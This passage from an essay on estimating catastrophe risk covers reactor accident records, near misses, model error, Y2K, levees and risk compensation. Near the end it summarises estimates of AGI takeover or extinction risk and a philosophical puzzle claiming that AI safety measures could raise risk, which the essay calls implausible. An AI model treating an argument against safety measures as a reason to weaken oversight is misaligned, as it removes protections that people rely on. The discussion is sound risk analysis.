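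The three Fukushima reactors are also closer to one trial than to three, because one wave flooded them all. Some experts would leave out Chernobyl as well, since its Soviet design differed greatly from Western ones. The calculation below uses the same 1.52 expected accidents however the actual accidents are counted.

| Accidents counted | Number | One in | Chance of at least this many at the goal |
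|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list | 8 | 1,900 reactor-years | 0.02% |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 reactor-years | 0.5% |
| At least 1% of the core melted | 5 | 3,000 reactor-years | 2% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,100 reactor-years | 20% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 7,600 reactor-years | 45% |

A definition of core damage that excludes accidents that melted only a few fuel elements is probably closer to what the assessments are meant to predict, so five is a better count than eight. Whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three depends on the purpose. Raju says that counting it once is incorrect because the denominator includes each reactor's years separately. He is right about the average rate, but treating three linked accidents as independent overstates the evidence that the record is not just bad luck.

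The 20% in the fourth row is still somewhat favorable to the industry. If reactors at the same site tend to fail together, the expected number of separate disasters under the goal is less than 1.52. For example, if every site had two reactors that always failed together, the expected number would be 0.76, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

The last row has a further problem because people mostly recognised what was wrong with Chernobyl's design after the accident, and removing failures whose causes are now known makes any record look better. An analyst who leaves Chernobyl out should also leave out the operating years of similar reactors, including those that never had an accident.

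The record is therefore much weaker evidence against the goal than Raju's count suggests. It still does not show that reactors met the goal, since even two accidents are slightly more than the goal allows.

### What the record says about new reactors

Raju's most dramatic results are about manufacturers' claims for particular new designs. Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once in two million reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents across the world's reactors by 2012 would have been 0.008. Raju calculates that the chance that the true rate is that low is less than one in a billion billion, even if Fukushima counts as one accident.

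This calculation applies the record of old reactors to new designs, which contributed almost none of the 15,247 reactor-years. Raju responds with a second model, in which reactors become steadily safer as the industry gains experience. Under that model, the manufacturers' figures still look almost impossible.

The second model, however, assumes that safety has improved by a factor of 50 at most, while Westinghouse's claim implies that its reactor is about 1,000 times safer than Raju's historical average. The model therefore rules out the claim largely by assumption, though Raju acknowledges that others could choose a different limit. The accidents give good reason to doubt the method behind such tiny numbers, but they do not directly test the AP1000.

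A record without accidents can also be weak evidence of a low accident rate. A 1975 study for the NRC, published four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, cited as significant that the type of reactor it examined had operated for about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. If the true rate had been one meltdown per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the study's own estimate, the chance of such a record would still have been 90%.

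### Learning from near misses

The worldwide average combines reactors from the 1960s with others that have had decades of improvements. Counting only recent American reactor-years would avoid this, but would leave very little data. The United States had no core-damage accident in the 3,440 reactor-years after 1979 that Wheatley and colleagues studied. Even if the risk had stayed at one in 3,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having no accident in that period would have been about one in three.

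They therefore also use near misses, which they call precursors. For each one, an analyst estimates the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. The estimated frequency is

f ≈ (sum of these probabilities) / (reactor-years)

Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there are no accidents but 41 near misses. Forty each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, and one had a 1 in 20 chance. Adding these chances gives an estimate of 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 accidents, or about one accident per 11,000 reactor-years. A count of accidents alone would have given zero.

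The table shows the results for different parts of the world.

| Region | Reactor-years | Core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years | Without the region's largest accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,300 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | – |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | – |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
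| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

The last column leaves out Three Mile Island, the events of 2011 at both Fukushima plants, and Chernobyl. The goal corresponds to 1.0 in the third column, so American reactors have probably met it since 1980. An NRC analysis put the rate for the decade before that at 23. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to changes plants made after Three Mile Island. Their results support the assessments' current estimates for American plants. These are below one in 10,000, and perhaps as low as one in 100,000 for plants with better safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards.

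This is the best reply to Raju because it uses hundreds of events instead of a handful and shows that a single average for all years can be badly out of date. It also shows the effect of adding and improving barriers at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, where the estimated risk fell sharply after the owner spent half a billion dollars on protected safety systems.

But the method is not fully independent of the assessments it is supposed to check, since analysts use the same kind of model to judge how close each near miss came to an accident. The probabilities for events outside the United States are also very rough, because Wheatley and colleagues derived them from each event's score on the international severity scale. One of the four authors works at the Leibstadt plant.

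A more basic limitation is that near misses provide little evidence about a cause that has not yet occurred. Before 2011, Japan's near misses would have given a rate not far above the goal. The tsunami raised it roughly tenfold in one day. An analyst could reasonably use the lower rate for a plant far from any coast, but for Japanese plants it would leave out the kind of event that disables many barriers at once.

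Fukushima Daini also shows how links between reactors affect this method. By these figures, each of its four reactors had about a 10% chance of core damage, so the expected number of damaged cores is 0.4, whether or not the reactors are linked. The chance of damage to all four is one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but could be close to one in ten if they all depend on one power line. An average frequency can therefore be correct without showing most of the risk of a very large catastrophe.

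### When the calculation itself is wrong

All these estimates assume that the analyst's model is correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that for very small risks, this assumption can matter more than anything in the model. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

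A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or someone miscalculated.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a reactor's risk assessment has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true risk is the historical average of one accident in about 3,000 reactor-years. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 1/3,000, or one in 300,000 per reactor-year, to the estimated risk, however small the risk reported in the assessment.

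| Reported risk per year | Risk allowing for a flaw | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1.02 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 76,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 8 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3,300 times |

The chance that the assessment is flawed adds little to an estimate near the regulator's goal, but it accounts for most of the risk when the estimate is as low as the AP1000's. Lowering that reactor's calculated risk from one in two million to one in a billion would therefore barely change the total risk. Like a shared cause of failure, an error in the assessment could affect every barrier in the calculation. To lower the total much further, the analyst needs better evidence that the assessment is sound, or a second argument that does not rely on the same assumptions.

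Such flaws do occur. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju recounts that it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimated rate. In 2008, an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, notes that the flow of helium substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

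Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models left out 30% of the significant nuclear near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. If the missing events were as dangerous on average as the others, adding them would raise the estimate by a factor of only about 1.4. The error would be much larger if analysts tend to miss the most dangerous events, which they might if those events involve unusual combinations of failures.

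The argument from model error is easy to misuse because it depends on the chance that an assessment is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is, and both are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues applied the argument to claims that the collider could not destroy the Earth. Finding a mistake in the proof that the collider is safe would not be much evidence that it is dangerous, so P(X | not A) could still be tiny. Someone who simply assumes a 1% chance of a flaw and a 10% chance of disaster if there is one will get a floor of one in 1,000 for any hazard, even an imaginary one.

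For reactors, the historical record gives some basis for the second number, but an old average may be too high for a new design. The record already includes accidents that happened because analysts overlooked something. The correction for model error therefore belongs in a calculated estimate, since adding it to an observed accident rate would count the same errors twice.

A flawed assessment can also be too pessimistic, for example because it left out a working barrier. This does not cancel out the risk of being too optimistic. Suppose an assessment reports one in a million, with an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being 100 times too high and a 10% chance of being 100 times too low. The overall probability is

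0.8 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/93,000

or about 11 times the reported figure. If the assessment is too pessimistic, the risk falls by less than one in a million. If it is too optimistic, the risk rises by almost one in 10,000.

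## What a protected past says about an unprotected hazard

Fire records mostly describe protected buildings, and the 15,247 reactor-years that Raju counted come from reactors with emergency cooling, backup power and inspectors. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, which forecasters call the *reference class*. Almost any base rate reflects the safeguards in place at the time of those cases.

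Suppose a region has had 5,000 dangerous chemical leaks, of which 10, or one in 500, became catastrophes. Barriers kept another 90 from becoming catastrophes, so they prevented 90% of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened. The chance that the next leak becomes a catastrophe depends on the barriers at its site.

| Barriers at the site of the next leak | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
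|---|---|---|
| The same as in the record | 10 / 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| None | 100 / 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Weaker ones that stop 60% | 1/50 × 0.4 | 1 in 125 |
| Better ones that stop 95% | 1/50 × 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same as in the record, credited twice | 1/500 × 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 (wrong) |

The correct rows all follow from one formula,

P(new) = P(record) × (1 − b_new) / (1 − b_old)

where b_old is the share of would-be catastrophes that barriers stopped in the past and b_new is the share they will stop now.

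The last row shows the same mistake as crediting an office block's sprinklers when the fire record already reflects their effect. If the next site has better gas detectors than the sites in the record, the analyst can take credit only for the improvement.

The estimated risk of catastrophe is much less certain for a site without barriers than for a protected one. The unprotected risk would be 1 in 100 if past barriers had stopped 80% of would-be catastrophes, and 1 in 5 if they had stopped 99%. People count catastrophes carefully but often keep no record of leaks that a valve stopped, so b_old, the share that past barriers stopped, is usually a guess.

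### Wars, famines and epidemics since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to see how often something kills a large part of humanity. He counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. Events that kill 10% are roughly a tenth as common, or 0.2% a year, so the chance of one in the next 25 years is about 5%.

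For most of this period, people had few of today's barriers. Ports quarantined ships and cities stored grain, but nobody had antibiotics, and the first vaccine dates from 1796. Steinhardt points out that the world has been much calmer since sometime in the 1950s. He thinks famines declined because food production and storage improved, and he hopes those improvements will last. He attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he fears may be ending.

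He does not adjust the 5% for any of this, because it comes from the average rate since 1500. Famines make up 8 of the 17 events in his full list, which starts before 1500. As a rough adjustment, if modern agriculture and food aid now prevent 90% of such famines, and nothing else has changed, the rate of events that kill 1% falls from 2% a year to about 1.2%.

An analyst might go further and use only the calm years, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. No event since 1961 has killed 1% of humanity within a decade. At the old rate of 2% a year, the chance of 65 years without one is

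e^(−0.02 × 65) = 27%

If barriers had cut the rate to a tenth, the chance of a whole lifetime without such a catastrophe would be 88%. Someone who had thought the original and reduced rates equally likely should now put about 76% on the reduced rate. A catastrophe-free lifetime is therefore only modest evidence that the world has become safer.

The right rate also depends on the hazard. Food reserves and antibiotics should lower an estimate for crop failure or plague. For a new disease that no existing drug or vaccine works against, the centuries before 1950 may be a better guide than the calm years since, at least until researchers develop a treatment.

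Steinhardt also argues that new technology alone cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Safeguards shaped that record too, since regulators, engineers and treaties restrained the more dangerous technologies. For AI, he instead looks for features shared with past causes of catastrophe, and AI has several, such as the ability to copy itself. He personally expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%.

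### Inventions that looked dangerous

Most technologies never threatened anyone, so their safe record is poor evidence about a dangerous one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff therefore counts only inventions that might have looked threatening at the time. These inventions are one of several reference classes he uses to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes and how they are combined. He calls the exercise rough and offers the results as priors, or starting points to adjust in light of other evidence.

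He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. None of them caused it, so dividing extinctions by inventions would give a risk of zero. To avoid this, he starts from a standard statistical prior whose average is 50%. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

1 / (2 + 2n)

The answer depends on how one counts. His estimates of 6.3%, 5% and 0.6% over 50 years correspond to about 7, 9 and 81 inventions.

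The formula has no term for barriers, though people took precautions against many dangerous inventions. Governments guarded nuclear weapons, most countries agreed to ban biological weapons, and biologists wrote containment rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

Suppose such barriers stopped 90% of the extinctions that the inventions would otherwise have caused, and that AGI had no barriers. If an unprotected invention has a risk r of causing extinction, a protected one has a risk of 0.1r, and the chance that n protected inventions cause no extinction is (1 − 0.1r)ⁿ. The last column below shows the estimates from applying the same prior to r and updating it on this record. Multiplying the earlier estimates by ten, as for the chemical leaks, would not be quite right, because they depend partly on the prior.

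| Inventions counted | Estimate from the formula | Estimate for an unprotected invention |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3% | 41% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 39% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 7% |

The 39% is mostly the original 50%, barely changed by the record, so it is not a good reason to think that AGI would probably be fatal or close to it. Even if all nine inventions would have been fatal without barriers, the barriers would still have had a nearly two in five chance of stopping every one. A short record of protected inventions is therefore very weak evidence about an unprotected one, in either direction.

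Freitas-Groff himself expects the estimates from inventions to be too high, because they start from 50% and ignore other evidence, such as humanity's long survival. This could offset the effect of the missing barriers, but nobody knows by how much. The record of threatening inventions is also unavoidably biased, because only survivors can compile it, so it can never include one that killed everybody.

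His other reference classes include different amounts of protection. Humanity had no defense against large asteroids until recently, so the geological record shows something close to the gross risk. New drugs, by contrast, must pass trials before American regulators approve them. About 1.4% of those approved between 2001 and 2010 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, but the rate for untested chemicals would be much higher.

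Car recalls are harder to interpret because a recall is itself a safeguard. Freitas-Groff notes that the share of cars with reported defects has risen over time, apparently because society demands more safety. An analyst who used recalls to measure danger would wrongly conclude that stricter regulation makes cars more dangerous.

He also considers what happened to large animals when humans arrived. In the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared suddenly, 62–80% of these species died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. A common explanation is that animals in Africa and much of Eurasia had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. This wariness affects the record in the same way as a barrier, though it isn't one in Sklet's sense because nobody planned it. If it explains the whole difference, it prevented about three quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise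 have happened in Africa and Eurasia. The true share is probably smaller, because the climate was also changing, by different amounts on different continents.

Freitas-Groff gives the animal comparisons more weight than the inventions. He says the animal comparisons might overstate the risk from AGI because humans may get to design it, whereas mammoths could not design their hunters. He mentions this safeguard but does not adjust the number for it.

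### New hazards and new barriers

A defender of the estimates based on past inventions could object that AGI should not be compared with an unprotected hazard. In 1945, no treaty limited nuclear weapons, and the first cars had no seat belts. People introduced these safeguards in response to the hazards. The record of past inventions therefore shows how inventions turn out in a society that reacts to danger, and AGI will arrive in such a society too.

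This is a good reason not to use the unprotected figure automatically. If people build barriers as good as the old ones in time, the protected record is the right guide. But the estimate then depends on s, the chance that they do:

P = s × P(with barriers) + (1 − s) × P(without barriers)

With the figures for the chemical leaks, this gives:

| Chance of comparable barriers in time | Chance of catastrophe |
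|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 500 |
| 99% | 1 in 459 |
| 90% | 1 in 263 |
| 50% | 1 in 91 |
| 0% | 1 in 50 |

An analyst who is 90% sure that people will build the barriers should therefore not treat them as certain and use 1 in 500, because more than half of the risk comes from the 10% chance that people won't build them.

Barriers have often come after an accident or a bad scare. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and HSE's detailed guide to fuel storage followed the explosion at Buncefield. Learning from accidents works if the early ones are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for their lessons to apply. People dispute whether either condition holds for AI, and they also dispute the value of s.

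Someone who accepts the objection also risks counting the reaction twice, because the record of past inventions already includes the normal response of governments and engineers. Lowering Freitas-Groff's 5% because governments will surely regulate AI is justified only if they are likely to do better than they did with earlier inventions.

### What near misses are evidence of

A list of catastrophes leaves out the events that nearly became catastrophes. A near miss usually shows that some barriers failed and that something else prevented the harm, and an analyst has to consider both.

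Suppose a plant's engineers expect each of its three barriers to fail 10% of the time. In 1,000 dangerous events, the first two barriers should fail together about 10 times, and the third should also fail in about one of those, causing a catastrophe. If the first two instead fail together 40 times and the third works every time, the first two are together four times worse than expected. The third is probably better than expected, because a barrier that fails 10% of the time has only a 1.5% chance of working 40 times in a row. The formula for a record without failures puts its failure rate at 1/82, or about 1.2%. The new estimate is therefore about 0.5 catastrophes per 1,000 events, half the original, even though there were four times as many near misses as expected.

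The calculation is different if luck prevented the harm. Suppose all three barriers failed, and a cloud of gas missed the nearby town because the wind was blowing away from it, as it does half the time. The next such cloud still has a 50% chance of reaching the town. Everyone already knew how often the wind blows that way, so the miss is no reason to lower that estimate.

People often lower their estimate of the hazard anyway. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss felt less at risk and made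 riskier choices than people who did not.

The effect extends beyond spacecraft to hurricanes. In Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin's *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), both risk professionals and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss, according to a press release on Newswise.

But the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes". They tested decisions about evacuating a house, taking a cruise in hurricane season and operating an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

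A later experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) suggests why. All the participants faced the threat of a hurricane. Some had no information about earlier storms, some read about a near miss that did no harm, and others read about a near miss with obvious bad effects. Those who read about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They were more optimistic than the others, which helped to explain their decisions, but their general appetite for risk was no greater.

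These experiments mostly asked people to imagine a danger, and behaviour in real storms may differ. In *Close encounters*, an article for a general audience, Dillon describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation when the second, Fran, approached.

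Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it does not show how dangerous they are. Estimating that danger requires the share of near misses that lead to disaster. Tinsley's claim is about the share of disasters that follow near misses, just as the 97% in Türkiye is a share of collapsed buildings.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

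On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations and found within minutes that there were no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators.

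An optimist can point out that in each of these four false alarms, other sensors or human judgement caught the warning system's mistake. A pessimist can reply that much depended on one man in 1983, and that another officer might have passed on the warning as genuine.

Both are right about the facts but disagree about what would have happened next. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors might still have noticed that ground radar showed nothing, and Soviet leaders might have refused to retaliate on the evidence of five missiles. Those steps have no published failure rates, so analysts have to guess them. Nuclear engineers assess near misses by adding up the chance that each one would have ended in an accident, and here that method gives very different answers depending on the guess.

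| Assumed chance that each alarm led to war | Average rate since 1979, from these four alarms | Chance that none of them led to war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One war in about 12,000 years | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | One war in about 1,200 years | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | One war in about 240 years | 81% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 50, but peace was by far the most likely result in every row, so the absence of war hardly helps to choose between them. Governments may also have kept other alarms secret, which would make all three rates too low.

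The four alarms may also have tested the barriers under fairly easy conditions. People probably doubted the warnings partly because they did not expect an attack. In a serious crisis, the same officers might expect one and be much readier to believe a faulty screen. The 1983 alarm came closest to testing the barriers in such a crisis, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. As with fire crews, the failure rate on ordinary days could be much lower than the rate in a crisis, when failure matters most.

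An analyst who lists nuclear weapons as one more invention that did not cause extinction leaves all this out. The analyst is treating the weapons as a plain success, much as the participants in the NASA experiment treated the lucky manager.

### The year 2000 problem

Many early computer programs saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. Engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900, and that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the faults, and very little went wrong on the day.

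Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth, and others that the repairs had worked. The quiet night fits both explanations.

| | With repairs | Without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was small | Few failures | Few failures |
| The hazard was large | Few failures, if the repairs worked | Many failures |

Suppose someone thought beforehand that a small and a large hazard were equally likely. If the hazard was small, the chance of a quiet night was 99%. If it was large, the repairs gave a 90% chance of one. After a quiet night, the probability that the hazard was small is

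0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

so the outcome has taught this person almost nothing. An analyst who counts the year 2000 as a false alarm, in order to show how rarely predicted disasters happen, is treating a protected case as an unprotected one.

Evidence about the hazard has to come from systems that nobody repaired. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain but also had few serious failures. If a large hazard would have left such a country only a 20% chance of getting through the night with few serious failures, the fact that it did so raises the probability that the hazard was small from 50% to 83%.

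However, these countries had some protection. They used some of the same software as everyone else, which its makers had often already corrected. Many of their essential services also depended less on computers, so failures would have done less harm. If a quiet night was 70% likely there even with a large hazard, the probability that the hazard was small rises only to 59%. The comparison supports the sceptics, but less strongly than they tend to assume.

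Direct evidence also showed that unrepaired systems could fail. In the late 1990s, some shop tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Before the date change, engineers also set the clocks on test systems forward and saw what failed. After it, a hospital computer in Sheffield that still had the fault miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

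These cases show that the fault was real and that the repairs prevented some harm. They are much weaker evidence that power grids or banks would have collapsed together, since a program can print the wrong date on an invoice and otherwise work normally. Estimating the chance of a collapse would have required recording, before each repair, how serious the fault was and whether staff could have worked around it.

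## Protection that increases what is exposed

The calculations so far have mostly changed the barriers and held everything else constant. An office block contains the same people with or without sprinklers. But people sometimes respond to protection by building in more dangerous places, driving faster or developing more powerful machines. An estimate that includes the protection but not this response is too low.

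### Levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. The American geographer Gilbert White studied why people live on such land and what they do about floods. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) wrote, "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." He blamed the high annual losses on people who had moved into the path of rivers. Governments mostly asked whether engineering works would cost less than the damage they prevented. White wanted them to consider other responses too, such as zoning and relocation.

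White, who did not oppose levees, praised New Orleans as an example of wise adjustment and described its land as fully protected. In 2005, levees and floodwalls there failed during Hurricane Katrina, and most of the city flooded.

*The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, in Resources, summarises a later study by White and five colleagues. The United States had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the 21 years after 1936, but average annual losses had kept rising. Developers often started building on a floodplain before engineers had begun the works meant to protect it. The country also had more property to lose, so the rising losses don't prove that the works failed.

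Levees tend to attract people and property to the land behind them, which is now called the *levee effect*. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018) write in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* that population and economic growth determine how much a town expands, and the levee influences where it expands. They also warn that protected residents may prepare less for floods, which would increase the damage to each house.

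### How much growth cancels a levee

Suppose a river floods a town once in 20 years on average, and a new levee reduces this to once in 100 years. If every flood destroys the same share of the property, the levee cuts the expected annual loss to a fifth. The expected loss stays below its old level as long as the property behind the levee grows less than fivefold.

In practice, less growth is enough, because the levee stops the smaller floods and lets the largest through. Suppose that four of the five floods in an average century are small and destroy 20% of the property, and the fifth is large and destroys 60%. If the town has $100 million of property, the expected loss without the levee is

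0.04 × $20 million + 0.01 × $60 million = $1.4 million a year

The levee removes only the first term, which leaves $0.6 million. Growth by a factor of 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, therefore cancels the benefit.

| Town | Property | Expected loss per year | Loss in the large flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $100 million | $1.4 million | $60 million |
| Levee, no growth | $100 million | $0.6 million | $60 million |
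| Levee, property doubles | $200 million | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| Levee, property triples | $300 million | $1.8 million | $180 million |
| Levee, property grows fivefold | $500 million | $3.0 million | $300 million |

The third row matters most for catastrophe risk. If a catastrophe means a loss above $100 million, the original town could not have one. With a levee and twice the property, the town has a 1% chance each year of having one, even though its average loss is lower than before.

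Some of this growth might have happened anyway. If the town would have doubled regardless, its expected loss without the levee would have been $2.8 million, and the levee still prevents more than half of that. An estimate of the town's current risk should include all the growth, even though only the growth that the levee caused should count against the levee.

A levee can also lower the risk for some people behind it and raise it for others. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one district in the Mississippi River system prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk for about a third of the homes they were meant to protect.

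### Measured growth behind levees

In the Netherlands, the urban area that a flood could reach grew sixfold during the 20th century. Most of this may be ordinary urban growth, so it does not show that flood defences attracted enough building to cancel a fivefold reduction in flooding. Di Baldassarre and colleagues also report that the share of urban land in flood-prone areas fell after a disastrous flood in 1953, then rose from about 27% to about 31% as the country built new defences. That rise means urban land in flood-prone areas grew by roughly a fifth relative to urban land elsewhere, which is a better guide to the levee effect than the sixfold growth.

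American studies have compared protected land with its surroundings more directly. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues) combined a national database of levees with decades of annual land-cover maps. After levee construction, urban expansion accelerated by 62% on the protected floodplains and by 29% in the counties around them. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees, though the effect faded over the following decades.

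These percentages describe the speed of building, not the amount of property. If expansion in a floodplain would otherwise have accelerated by 29%, like its county's, then expansion after the levee was 1.62/1.29, or 1.26, times as fast as it would have been without the levee. The built-up area would be at most 26% larger as a result, because the buildings already there when the levee was built are the same in both cases. An effect of this size would cancel only a small part of the levee's benefit in the example, where the break-even factor is 2.3, but it would still make the large flood up to 26% more destructive.

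The true effect could be larger in some places. The study measured area, which misses taller buildings and more expensive contents. Developers who build before a levee is finished also make growth look faster in the years before construction, so the study misses part of the response. The effect also varies a lot around the average. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an article about the same research, includes counties where growth slowed after a levee was built.

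Ding and colleagues found that the effect weakened and then reversed after the late 1970s. They attribute this to laws that restricted building on floodplains. That is plausible, although some floodplains may instead have run out of empty land.

Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies and judged that 39 gave conclusive evidence of the levee effect or a similar paradox, while only three reported its absence or mitigation. Researchers tend to study places where they already suspect the effect, so these counts don't show how often it occurs behind levees in general. The review also argues that growth behind a levee doesn't prove the paradox by itself, because the people there may be well prepared for a flood.

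Evidence on how protection affects preparedness is mixed. In a survey in north-eastern Italy, residents largely agreed that protective structures eliminated the possibility of serious damage, with an average score of 3.92 out of 5. But studies in Germany and France found that households in protected areas can take more precautions than those elsewhere. German households behind levees were also more likely to have flood insurance, because of how the insurance system works.

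### Drivers and car safety

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about cars. Since the 1960s, American rules had required new cars to have seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict the death rate without the rules, and found that the actual rate was about the same. He concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of the benefit. Some of his data also suggested that fewer occupants and more pedestrians had died, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

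Psychologists call this *risk compensation*. The more a device protects drivers, the more often they would have to crash to cancel its benefit. If a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, drivers would have to crash twice as often. For the devices Peltzman studied, 20% more crashes would have been enough. His claim could therefore be true even if drivers became only somewhat more reckless, but a modest error in his prediction could also hide a real benefit.

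Later evidence mostly points to a smaller offset. Leon Robertson compared cars built before and after the rules and found fewer occupant deaths in the newer ones, without a corresponding increase in pedestrian deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The reduction was smaller than the government had assumed, but that could be because official estimates overstated how well belts protect on real roads.

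The best evidence for a large offset comes from Munich taxis. Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis that had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, to otherwise similar taxis that didn't. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns.

Offsetting is most likely when people notice the protection and gain something by taking more risk. A taxi driver can feel anti-lock brakes working on a wet road and use them to finish a journey sooner. Few drivers know whether their car has a collapsible steering column, so having one is unlikely to change how they drive. Seat belts are visible, but they help only in a crash, which most drivers don't expect to have.

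The person who gains does not have to be the one in danger. American codes often allow a larger office block if it has sprinklers, and the developer may benefit from the extra space, but the people inside are the ones at risk from fire. Levees meet both conditions, because everyone can see them and the flat land behind them is often close to jobs and transport. Rules can still prevent the response, for example by banning new houses there.

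### Could AI safety measures increase the risk?

In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that some safety measures could increase the existential risk from AI by letting systems become more powerful before they fail. They present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make her injuries worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

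1. *Certain Failure*: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse*: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. *Common Decency*: one should not do something if one expects it to make things go worse.

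It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to a more dangerous scalpel later. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader asked whether they had assumed their conclusion. The conclusion does follow almost immediately from the premises, so the argument depends on whether those premises are true.

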